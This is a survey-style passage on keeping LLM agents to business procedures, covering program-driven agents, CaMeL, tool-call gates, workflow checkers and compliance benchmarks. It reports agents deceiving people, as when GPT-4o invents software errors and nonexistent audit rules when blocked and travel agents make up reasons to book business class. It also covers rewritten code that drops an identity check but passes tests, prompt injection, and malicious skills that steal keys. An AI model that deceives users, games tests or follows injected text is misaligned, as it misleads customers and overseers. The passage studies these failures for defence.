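| Collection | On script: ReAct | On script: FlowAgent | Off script: ReAct | Off script: FlowAgent |
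|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half on every collection when users went off script, a decline Shi and colleagues call slight. It still did much better than ReAct in those conversations, while the two were close when users stayed on script, so software that keeps track of the procedure seems to help most when the user disrupts it. The scores measure whether users got what they wanted, so they don't show how often either agent broke the required order.

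It is unclear whether the advice or the blocking improved success more. In a separate off-script test, removing the blocking lowered success on the in-house conversations only from 57.3% to 55.7%, and removing the advice as well lowered it to 43.8%. On SGD, removing the blocking alone cut success from 16.7% to 8.3%, and removing the advice as well made little further difference.

### A program that grows as it runs

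*LLM-as-Code* keeps control in the program but doesn't fix the whole graph in advance. Some functions call the model, and the model's output can trigger further functions, each with its own code and model calls. A program might prompt the model with "which stage next?" and use the answer to choose among branches the developer wrote. For an open-ended job such as looking for security holes, the program runs a loop with a maximum number of steps, and the model chooses what to do at each step.

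The structure also determines what the model reads. An ordinary agent's context grows with every step. In this design, the context for each model call contains the functions that led to it and a short summary of each finished branch, so the context grows with the depth of the calls. The shop's model can judge eligibility from the policy and the order without reading fifty earlier messages. But a summary can omit something important, such as the customer's remark that the coat was a gift.

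The guarantee for the refund could fail because *LLM-as-Code* lets the model use any tool it needs within a step. If the eligibility step included `issue_refund`, the model could pay the customer before the program reached the approval step. So the shop must limit the tools in each step or also put a gate on the refund.

The design also lets a model rewrite a function that fails its tests, and the program adopts the new version once it passes. The new code then runs the same way every time. But if the tests only include customers who pass verification, a rewritten refund function could drop the identity check and still pass the tests.

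### Is it a mistake to let the model choose?

*LLM-as-Code* calls giving a model control over the order of steps a "category error", because loops, branches and sequences have to run exactly as specified and a model samples its decisions. A better model makes fewer mistakes but still cannot guarantee that the steps run as specified. In the paper's example of a report on eight web pages, a three-line loop summarises each page once, while a model that controls the steps may fetch the first page twice and skip the fifth.

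The argument is right about guarantees, and the example works because choosing the next page takes no judgement. But the lack of a guarantee matters only as much as the harm a mistake would do. Fetching a page twice wastes a few seconds, and if a summary is missing, a person can ask for it. The paper also relies on errors multiplying over a long run, which assumes that the agent doesn't notice and repair them.

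Like a program, a gate can guarantee that an unverified customer never gets a refund, and it leaves every other decision to the agent. A program has a clearer advantage when a step must happen, such as writing the log entry.

Many branches also depend on the model's judgement. In the refund program, the line that compares `eligible` with "yes" runs exactly as written, but the model's answer determines which branch is taken. When a program prompts the model to pick the next stage, the model is again choosing the next step, though from a short list, which is safer than choosing from every available tool. The two designs then differ in how much the model may decide, and that difference is hard to call a category error.

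*LLM-as-Code* accepts that a model may be better than code at directing research or brainstorming that has no known structure. This limits its advice to putting steps in code when the developer already knows them, which is good engineering.

The paper's main evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. The paper's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model working alone, with up to 100 steps. Those two averages cannot cover the same tasks. On the three groups of tasks for which the paper reports both scores, the agent scored 93.5% against the model's 78.5% in the Chrome browser, 80.0% against 60.2% on tasks that span several applications, and 100% against 91.7% on operating-system tasks.

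The improvement is still large, but its cause is uncertain. The developers built their agent for those three groups, so some of the gain may come from task knowledge they wrote into the code. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they didn't test a model with the same knowledge in its prompt. The scores also measure task success rather than compliance.

### Plans made before the data arrives

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, protects against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in an email or a web page. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program for it, which an interpreter then runs. A second model reads the emails and pages, and can fill in values such as a date or an address but cannot add a step.

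Related designs vary in how fixed the plan is. In *SPA* (2026), a plan consists of tool calls, isolated model calls, conditions and loops, and every tool or model call must have a stated purpose. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), the model can end one plan and write another, which helps it handle unexpected events but gives it another chance to leave out a step.

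Planning everything in advance is much harder when the agent works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to OSWorld, where the planner must allow for pop-ups, missing buttons and programs that are already open. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on a benchmark with ordinary tools. About half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

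Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks when it looked at the screen before each action. With a plan fixed in advance, the agent solved 57% of these at least once in five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt. In a test with a smaller model, instructions to have the plan check the screen before each action raised success within three attempts from 18% to 58%.

A rival design that consults the planner before every step, while still hiding the data from it, solved about as many tasks as CaMeL. It used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. In both designs, misleading content on the screen can still send the program down the wrong branch of a valid plan.

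CaMeL also doesn't meet the shop's needs because it trusts the user. It protects the user from outsiders by basing the plan on the user's request, but the shop needs protection from users who pretend to be someone else. A customer's message shouldn't decide whether there is an identity check. The model that writes the plan can also leave out the check, and the interpreter will then run the plan without it. The shop would have to write the plan itself or verify every plan against its rules, as Soteria does.

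### What a fixed order costs

A program handles only the situations that its developer thought of. Qiu and colleagues tested their program on ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science experiments, and it solved 17 of 30 tasks, compared with 13 for ReAct. Both failed on some experiments in plant growth and genetics, where the agent had to discover things that no fixed procedure could anticipate. The refund program passes unexpected requests to staff, which is safe but doesn't save the shop much work if a third of customers want something slightly unusual.

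Someone also has to write the program and keep it up to date. Qiu and colleagues' programs for leave requests, app crashes and memory failures were 87, 290 and 332 lines long. A model drafts the code from a description, and more than 90% of 53 workflows passed their checks within five rounds of discussion with a person. Some of the rest failed because the company's rules contradicted each other. Writing the programs exposed these contradictions, which an agent reading the same rules in its prompt might have resolved differently between runs.

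The benefit in task success may also be shrinking as models improve. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the program beat the best competing method by 18.5 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and 17.6 with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the competing method already did well. Results on ALFWorld suggest the same trend. In 2024 a state machine raised GPT-3.5's success rate there by 28 points over ReAct, whereas Qiu and colleagues' program raised Claude Sonnet 4's by only 6, from 91.0% to 97.0%. These were different systems, and a model at 91% has little room to improve. Still, a company that adopts a rigid program only to complete more tasks may no longer need it in a year.

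Better models do much less to weaken the case for a guarantee. The refund procedure is short, rarely changes and moves money, so the program takes little work to write and removes a risk that testing can't rule out. For a travel agent that rearranges a family's holiday after a cancelled flight, a fixed order would probably do more harm than good, and gates on payments and bookings would protect the important steps.

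A company can also combine the two approaches. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system in which agents reason freely when they look things up, while long pipelines follow fixed graphs that pause at uncertain points for a scientist's approval. A model decides which way to handle each request. At the shop, an agent could freely answer questions about sizes and delivery, and start the refund program when a customer wants money back. As long as only that program can call `issue_refund`, an agent that misreads a request will annoy the customer but can't pay anyone.

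### When the graph is wrong

Software will follow a graph even if the graph is faulty. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a loop between agents that ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. In the paper's version of the loop, an analysis step passes its work to a verification step, which always passes it back. Each step looks fine by itself, and the software for building the graph accepts the loop.

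In a study of 861 reports from users of 13 popular workflow tools, 783 concerned mistakes in the workflow itself. Only about a quarter of these mistakes, such as a branch that leads nowhere, were visible in the arrows between steps. The rest depended on how the steps behave. For example, two steps may run at the same time and save to the same place, so one result overwrites the other.

Their tool, APSIS, looks for such mistakes before anyone runs the workflow. It translates workflows from six of the building tools into a common graph, which also records details such as which inputs a step needs and what happens when two results conflict. It then searches the graph for 12 patterns of error, including loops with no exit, branches to steps that don't exist, coordinating agents with tools they shouldn't have, and human approvals in the wrong order. APSIS assumes that a model choosing between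 branches could take any of them.

The researchers tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each. It flagged 84% of the faulty ones and 8% of the corrected ones, taking less than a second for each. The building tools' own checks caught none of the 135 faults. Three leading language models flagged 77% to 88% of the faulty workflows, but also 49% to 67% of the corrected ones. When APSIS checked only the arrows, and not how the steps behave, it found half of the faults.

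In a test where half of the workflows were faulty, 91% of APSIS's warnings were correct. That share would be lower in ordinary use, where faults are rarer. If 50 out of 1,000 workflows had a fault, APSIS would find 42 of them and raise about 76 false alarms, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct. That many false alarms is still reasonable for a check that runs once before release.

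APSIS also found 36 previously unknown faults in public projects, and developers had fixed 33 of them by the time the paper appeared. One example from Nvidia could lose results when several steps ran at once. In another project, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. A fixed order should prevent skipped checks like this, but the graph itself omitted this one.

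The 12 patterns describe mistakes that are wrong in almost any workflow. They don't include the shop's own rules, so APSIS could approve a graph that issues the refund before verification. The shop can test for this by deleting the "verified" arrow and checking whether any path still leads from the start to `issue_refund`. If none does, no run can reach the refund without a successful verification, whichever branches the model picks. APSIS's rule language accepts new patterns, so a developer could probably add this check.

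These tests don't detect a rule that is missing because nobody thought to write it. For example, the refund program at the start of this section would pass, but if the customer asks for the same $240 again the next day, it doesn't check whether the shop has already paid.

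## How well the constraints hold up in tests

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often a running agent breaks the procedure and to see what it does when software stops it. Checking a formula or a graph before release doesn't show either. Each benchmark simulates a company with a written manual, a set of tools, and requests that make the rules hard to follow. Four benchmarks recur in research on procedures. Their scoring software examines different things, and an agent that skips a required identity check can pass two of them.

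### Four benchmarks and what they check

Soteria and PolicyGuide were tested on τ²-bench, and MENTOR on tasks adapted from it. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent receives the company's policy as text. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies the benchmark's airline domain, which has 50 tasks. The airline's tools mostly leave it to the agent to enforce the policy. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even a non-refundable one. After each task, the scoring software compares the final database with the correct one. If the refund agent paid the coat's real owner without verifying anyone's identity, the databases would match and the agent would pass.

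*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,411 tasks based on manuals of standard operating procedures (SOPs), which industry experts wrote for 12 kinds of business, including patient registration and dangerous goods. The agent's tools return stored answers and don't act on a live system. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent's final output matches the answer key, so an agent could skip a check and still pass.

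The similarly named SOPBench would catch the skipped check. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SOPBench*, wrote each procedure twice, as text for the agent and as a program that works out what should have happened. It has 167 tools, seven areas of customer service and over 900 tests. They called an earlier version *AgentOrca* (2025). There, an agent passes a test only if it meets three conditions:

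1. It never carries out an action whose conditions are unmet.
2. The final database matches the one the program produces.
3. The required checks come before the action that depends on them.

The researchers generate tests by varying which conditions hold. A refund that depends on identity, eligibility and approval has eight combinations, and the agent should pay in only one. An agent that refused every request would still leave the database in the correct state in the other seven. The third criterion for passing a test is meant to catch agents that guess the outcome without checking the conditions.

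*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind MENTOR, presents a benchmark of 285 tasks in six areas. Software sampled parts of a manual, favouring parts that earlier samples had missed. GPT-5.4 then wrote concrete requests for each sample, with checks on the execution trace such as "this call must occur" or "this call must not". It separately wrote a formal description of which calls the manual permits at each point. The solver Z3 then searched for traces of up to 16 calls that satisfied the checks but broke the formal description, or the reverse, and GPT-5.4 repaired whichever seemed wrong.

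A trace check can still be too loose. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must check the stock before it assigns a warehouse worker to fetch an item. The formula requires that

∃ *i* < *j*: *t*ᵢ = *check_inventory* ∧ *t*ⱼ = *assign_picker*,

where *t*ᵢ is the tool called at step *i*. An agent that assigns a worker, checks the stock and assigns a worker again satisfies this formula. The equivalent for the shop would accept a refund to an unverified customer as long as a verification and a second refund followed. MANTRA's language can exclude such traces with a further check that forbids the early call, but someone has to include it.

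The following scores are for agents without a guard.

| Benchmark | What the checker compares | Examples of scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | Final database | GPT-5.2: 61% of runs |
| SOP-Bench | Final output | Claude 4 Opus: 72% of tasks |
| SOPBench | Actions, database and order of checks | Many leading models of 2025: 30–50% of tests |
| MANTRA, retail | Required and forbidden calls, and their order | GPT-5.4 mini: 35% of runs |

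These figures probably understate what a current agent can do, because none of them comes from the strongest models of late 2026. In Anand and colleagues' tests of MENTOR, Qwen3.6 with no guard got 82% of AgentOrca's banking tasks and 87% of its healthcare tasks right in all five runs. The older Llama 3.1 did not get any task right in all five runs.

### How a score can mislead

In SOP-Bench, Claude 4 Opus marked almost every task as complete, but its output was correct in only about 70% of them. In one setting, it finished every task on the manual for checking business customers but got 31% right, so the completion rate alone would not have revealed the errors.

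An agent can also make a mistake and still produce the correct output. While testing MENTOR, Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench's checker doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so it accepts some traces that break the manual. They therefore left the benchmark out of their main results. Such a checker would accept a call to `verify_identity` for the wrong customer if the final output was correct.

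Reading the arguments too literally causes the opposite error. Some of MANTRA's generated checks required an exact delivery address, so "London, United Kingdom" would fail a check for "London, UK". Others expected city names where the booking tool used airport codes. The researchers found these checks by reading every task that had passed automatic validation, and removed or corrected them. According to Reddy and colleagues, an earlier release of τ²-bench's airline domain also contained labelling errors, which limited how well any agent could score.

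The score also depends on the code around the model. On SOP-Bench's aircraft inspections, Claude 4 Opus succeeded in 45% of tasks with a plain tool-calling loop and 97% with a ReAct loop. On content moderation, the plain loop did better (36% against 27%). With the ReAct loop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 63.3%, less than the older Claude Sonnet 4 at 68.7%. A company that upgrades its model therefore needs to test the whole agent again, even if the new model is better in general.

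Of the 10,895 checks that failed in MANTRA's tests of six models, 76% failed because the agent never made a required call, 20% because it made a forbidden one, and only 2% because it made the right calls in the wrong order. Every model did worst on order in AgentLTL's tests, but the two benchmarks classify failures differently. When an agent breaks the rule "verify before refund" by issuing a refund without any verification, MANTRA counts a missing call, while AgentLTL, which scores complete sequences, counts an order failure.

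The missing calls were mostly lookups. In one task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order that could no longer be changed. In all five runs, Qwen3.6 made six lookups, found this out and changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up the order, immediately tried to make the swap, and failed all five runs. On the airline and retail tasks, Qwen3.6 always looked something up before trying to change anything, and it also performed best of the six models on those tasks. The researchers suggest that smaller models could learn the same habit.

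### Running each task several times

A single run can't distinguish an agent that always handles a request correctly from one that usually does. The measure pass^k is the probability that *k* independent runs of the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

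Suppose the shop tests two agents on ten requests, five times each. Agent A handles eight requests correctly every time and the other two never. Agent B handles each request correctly in four of its five runs. Each agent succeeds in 40 of its 50 runs. For Agent B, pass^2 is C(4, 2) / C(5, 2) = 6/10.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 80% | 60% |
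| pass^5 | 80% | 0% |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 100% |

The shop can identify the two requests that Agent A fails and send similar ones to its staff. Agent B could fail on any request, so the shop can't tell which ones to send. But if real requests resemble the test, each agent will fail one customer in five. A high pass^k shows that an agent is predictable, but the shop still needs the plain failure rate to know how many customers the agent will fail.

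The choice of measure can change which model looks better. On MANTRA's retail tasks, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS succeeded in 41.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 35.4%. But GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five runs on 24.6% of tasks, compared with 19.3% for GPT-OSS. The margins of error are around ten percentage points, so either difference could be due to chance.

Five runs are also far too few to reveal rare violations, such as an identity check that the agent skips once in 100 runs.

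### Violations that raise no error

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, five times on each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. For example, the agent cancelled a booking that the policy protected.

The researchers then put four gates in front of the tools. Each is a short Python function that checks the proposed call against the database and gives a reason if it rejects the call:

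- Cancel a booking only if the fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown allow it.
- Never change the number of passengers.
- Charge correctly for bags, and don't remove any against the policy.
- Read a record before changing it.

The gates had the following effect on pass^k:

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
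| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

If every task had the same 29.6% chance of success, the agent without gates would get 0.296⁵ ≈ 0.2% of tasks right in all five runs. It actually did so for 8% of tasks, so it did some tasks reliably and rarely succeeded at others. With the gates, it got more than three times as many tasks right in all five runs. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same gain, 12.3 percentage points compared with 12.4 in the first test.

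Of the 31 additional successful runs, 25 were on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. The change on the other tasks could be due to chance. In one task, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbade. Across several models and settings, the gated agent resisted in all 16 runs, while agents without gates resisted at most once in 16. The gate looks up the facts in the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect it.

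Reddy and colleagues compared the calls each gate blocked with the benchmark's correct solutions. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. The baggage gate was just as deterministic, but its rule was badly encoded.

Removing the cancellation gate from a set of five gates lowered the success rate by only 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6. These results, from the researchers' own tests, make their conclusion that the cancellation gate was responsible for almost all of the improvement less certain.

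The gates still blocked calls in 43 of 250 runs by a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers didn't repeat this test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. In independent work by Zhang and colleagues, a gate raised a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 39% to 54% in the same airline setting, but it didn't help a smaller Qwen model that rarely broke the policy.

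Gates made no clear difference on eight tasks from τ²-bench's retail shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. This suggests that building the identity check into `issue_refund` itself would be an even simpler remedy for the shop.

Several details of the study affect how far a company can rely on it. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks they used to choose which gates to use. They didn't check whether a firmer prompt would have done as well. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks picked for this kind of violation, so a developer who reported only those tasks would make the gates look more than twice as effective. If a gate crashes, the researchers' software lets the call through. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a gate on refunds should block the payment when it fails.

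To score an agent, τ²-bench's software replays the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the airline environment, which has no gates. The replay would carry out calls that the gates had blocked, so Reddy and colleagues had to delete those calls from the record before scoring.

### What agents do when software stops them

A blocked agent doesn't always find a permitted way to help. On one airline task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly hit a gate and failed all five times. Agents can also respond to a block with a false explanation, which a record of tool calls won't show.

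Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, began with an incident in an early deployment test of a banking agent running on GPT-4o. When a user threatened the agent, it replied with invented software error messages, then went back to work once the user relented. The researchers then simulated bank agents whose software blocked the one thing the customer wanted. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and at each of nine levels the researchers added pressure or removed another honest way for the agent to respond.

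At the four lowest levels, the agent invented no obstacles in 360 turns. At two higher levels, it invented obstacles in six of eight 60-turn sessions, between 1 and 30 times in each of the six. In one case it blamed a slow hand-off between two internal systems, although its instructions mentioned no such systems. Correct data helped only if the agent received it early, but this finding comes from single trials.

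The experiments show that GPT-4o could do this, but not that deployed agents often do. The researchers tested no other model and deliberately made the rules impossible to satisfy. They describe the behaviour as spontaneous, but the instructions they added at some levels permitted "plausible explanations" or hinted at evasive strategies. Their count also depends on which behaviour is included, since it is zero at the fifth level even though the agent had by then begun to cite audit restrictions that didn't exist.

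The agent sometimes behaved badly even when it didn't invent obstacles. At the lowest levels, it revealed data from its instructions 62 times. The researchers classify this as an honest alternative to inventing obstacles, but a bank would count both as violations.

In the shop, this would most likely be an agent that can't get past the identity gate and falsely tells the customer that the payment system is down. No money moves and the trace breaks no rules, so a checker that examines only tool calls and the database would pass the run. The low levels of the experiment suggest giving the agent something true to say. The gate's rejection could include a sentence for the customer, such as "I can't issue this refund until you enter your security code", and the agent could have a tool for passing the case to a person.

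In MANTRA's airline, retail and telecom tasks, the most common forbidden tool call was a transfer to a human when the agent should have handled the request itself, so the transfer tool needs its own rule.

Agents may also look for another way to reach their goal. Anand and colleagues saw travel-booking agents make up an urgent reason to book business class. The shop's gate should therefore take its facts from the database, not from the agent's arguments. The gate also can't stop actions it doesn't cover, so the shop should give the agent only the tools the job requires and bring in a person after a series of blocked calls.

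### Vague manuals, long manuals and insistent customers

Benchmarks tend to use clearer rules than companies do. Nandi and colleagues reproduce a real patient-registration procedure that tells staff to verify insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how, or why they should do it twice. Experienced staff probably know, but the researchers report that such instructions confuse language models. They wrote some ambiguity into SOP-Bench's manuals but didn't measure its effect separately.

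MANTRA kept 285 of its 703 generated tasks. The researchers discarded tasks that still needed a person's judgement after five rounds of repair, and they observed that the disagreements over such tasks came mainly from ambiguous passages. Its scores therefore reflect how well agents follow the clearer parts of a manual.

There is little evidence on how a manual's length affects agents' success. The longest manual in SOP-Bench, for labelling video, has 4,492 tokens, and agents succeeded on 28% of its tasks. They succeeded on 84% of tasks with a fraud-detection manual that has 2,576 tokens and far more decision points. Nandi and colleagues suggest that agents may find it harder to locate information in a long text than to follow branches, but they acknowledge that the two manuals differ in other ways. The video manual came with 26 tools, but the task needed only 6. When the researchers removed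 the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%, so at least part of the difficulty came from the list of tools.

Neither manual is long for a current model. MANTRA's manual on airline cabin safety has 16,644 words. In 21% of its failures on this manual, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied without calling any tool. The researchers suspect the manual's length is the cause but didn't test this.

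Researchers have studied long runs even less. SOP-Bench's agents stop after 10 or 15 rounds. AgentLTL's procedures run to 50 tool calls, but its tools only do arithmetic.

Users who argue make agents less reliable. In AgentOrca, users sometimes tried to talk the agent out of a rule, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on healthcare fell as low as 25%, compared with 39% in the main test. SOPBench also reports that users could easily get agents to overlook procedures. These models are old, and later ones may resist better. A gate that checks the database, like the one on cancellations, doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist.

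### Rules that get lost between components

A company may split the work of issuing a refund among several agents. One talks to the customer, another checks the order and a third issues the payment. The first agent's context shows that it hasn't verified the customer. If that agent passes on only "refund requested for the coat, order A-1097, delivered", the third agent has no grounds to withhold the payment.

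Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this *constraint drift*. A rule drifts when it stops governing the actions it was meant to govern, even if it still appears in the original instructions. They distinguish five forms, which could occur at the shop as follows:

- *Memory drift*: a summary leaves out that nobody has verified the customer.
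- *Authority drift*: an agent with permission to look up orders starts issuing refunds.
- *Information-flow drift*: the customer's security code ends up in a message to another agent.
- *Accountability drift*: the log shows a refund but no evidence that anyone had authorised it.
- *Utility-induced drift*: the company tunes its agents to close more requests, and they learn to skip the check.

Their remedy is to store each important rule as a signed record, with a version number, an expiry date and a description of where it applies. Agents pass on a reference to the record, so the rule doesn't depend on their summaries. Before an important action *a*, software requires that

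*allow*(*a*) = *current* ∧ *authorised* ∧ *in scope* ∧ *data may go there* ∧ *all rules hold* ∧ *evidence recorded*.

An agent working from an outdated set of rules fails the first condition. The researchers sketch a proof that no important action can escape the current rules if every such action passes through this check and the software correctly identifies all of its effects. The second assumption is hard to meet because a single command can change many things.

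A reduced version was tested on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in groups of agents. The table gives the share of runs that exposed private data.

| Protection | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Check on every transfer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

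With the filter, private data still passed between agents in more than two-thirds of runs, though a company that read only the final answers would think the problem was nearly solved. The result in the last row is weaker evidence because the software removed data from finished recordings, so no agent had to work without the missing information or had a chance to send it another way. The experiment covered only information flow and the audit log, so it is still untested whether signed records would stop an agent from leaving "identity not verified" out of a summary.

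In a further comparison on the same recordings, the strictest policy would have ranked first on leak rate alone because it let no forbidden data through, but it also removed everything the final answers were supposed to contain.

### Procedures that hostile text can change

Companies increasingly store procedures as *skills*, reusable modules of instructions or code that an agent loads when needed. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey of this practice, cites a benchmark in which skills written by people raised agents' success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points. The shop should therefore be wary of an agent that updates its own refund procedure from experience.

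Skills from outside sources can also be malicious. The survey describes a campaign in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 such skills in a marketplace for agents and used them to steal passwords and keys. An agent that reads its refund procedure from a file will follow whatever the file contains, so anyone who can edit the file can remove the identity check. CaMeL's defence is to plan before the agent reads outside data, which doesn't help if the hostile text is in the procedure the agent plans from.

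A gate has the same weakness if the agent can edit the gate's rules or the records those rules depend on. The shop can keep both where neither the agent nor customers can edit them, and have a person review each change. The four benchmarks above test agents on a fixed manual, so they can't measure how well these protections work.

### Guarantees, assumptions and gaps

Most of the evidence for these approaches comes from the systems' developers, who used simulated companies or artificial tools. Some of MENTOR's results come from a benchmark its developers built, although it also did well on AgentOrca.

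| Approach | What it guarantees | Under what assumption | Who tested it, and on what | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Nothing | – | Many groups, in simulated companies | Rare violations, which five runs per task can't reveal |
| Training | Nothing, though it can make violations rarer | Real requests resemble the training examples | Mostly the developers, on harmful prompts; for procedures, one small model with artificial tools | Large models on real procedures |
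| Masking the reasoning text | The text has the required form, or each formal inference is valid | The developer controls the token probabilities, and the model states its premises correctly | The developers, mostly on logic puzzles | Whether an agent's tool calls then follow its reasoning |
| Gate on tool calls (Agent-C, AgentSpec, AgentLTL) | A forbidden call doesn't run | The rule and the facts are right, every route to the action passes through the gate, and the gate blocks when it fails | Mostly the developers, in simulated companies or with arithmetic tools | The harm from stopping a run after an irreversible step |
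| Gate with advice or a verified plan (MENTOR, Soteria) | The same as a gate; the advice adds no guarantee | The translation of the manual and any labels are right | The developers, in simulated companies | Real customers |
| Program or workflow graph | Steps run in the order written | The program contains every required step, and only the program can call the protected tools | Mostly the developers, on benchmarks; one company's uncontrolled operating figures | In most cases, compliance as distinct from task success |
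| Plan fixed before reading outside data (CaMeL) | Outside text can't add a step | The user is honest, and the plan contains the required checks | Researchers working on the design, on simulated tasks | Users who lie about who they are |
| Signed rules passed between agents | No important action escapes the current rules | Software checks every such action and identifies all its effects | The developers, on recorded runs | Live agents |
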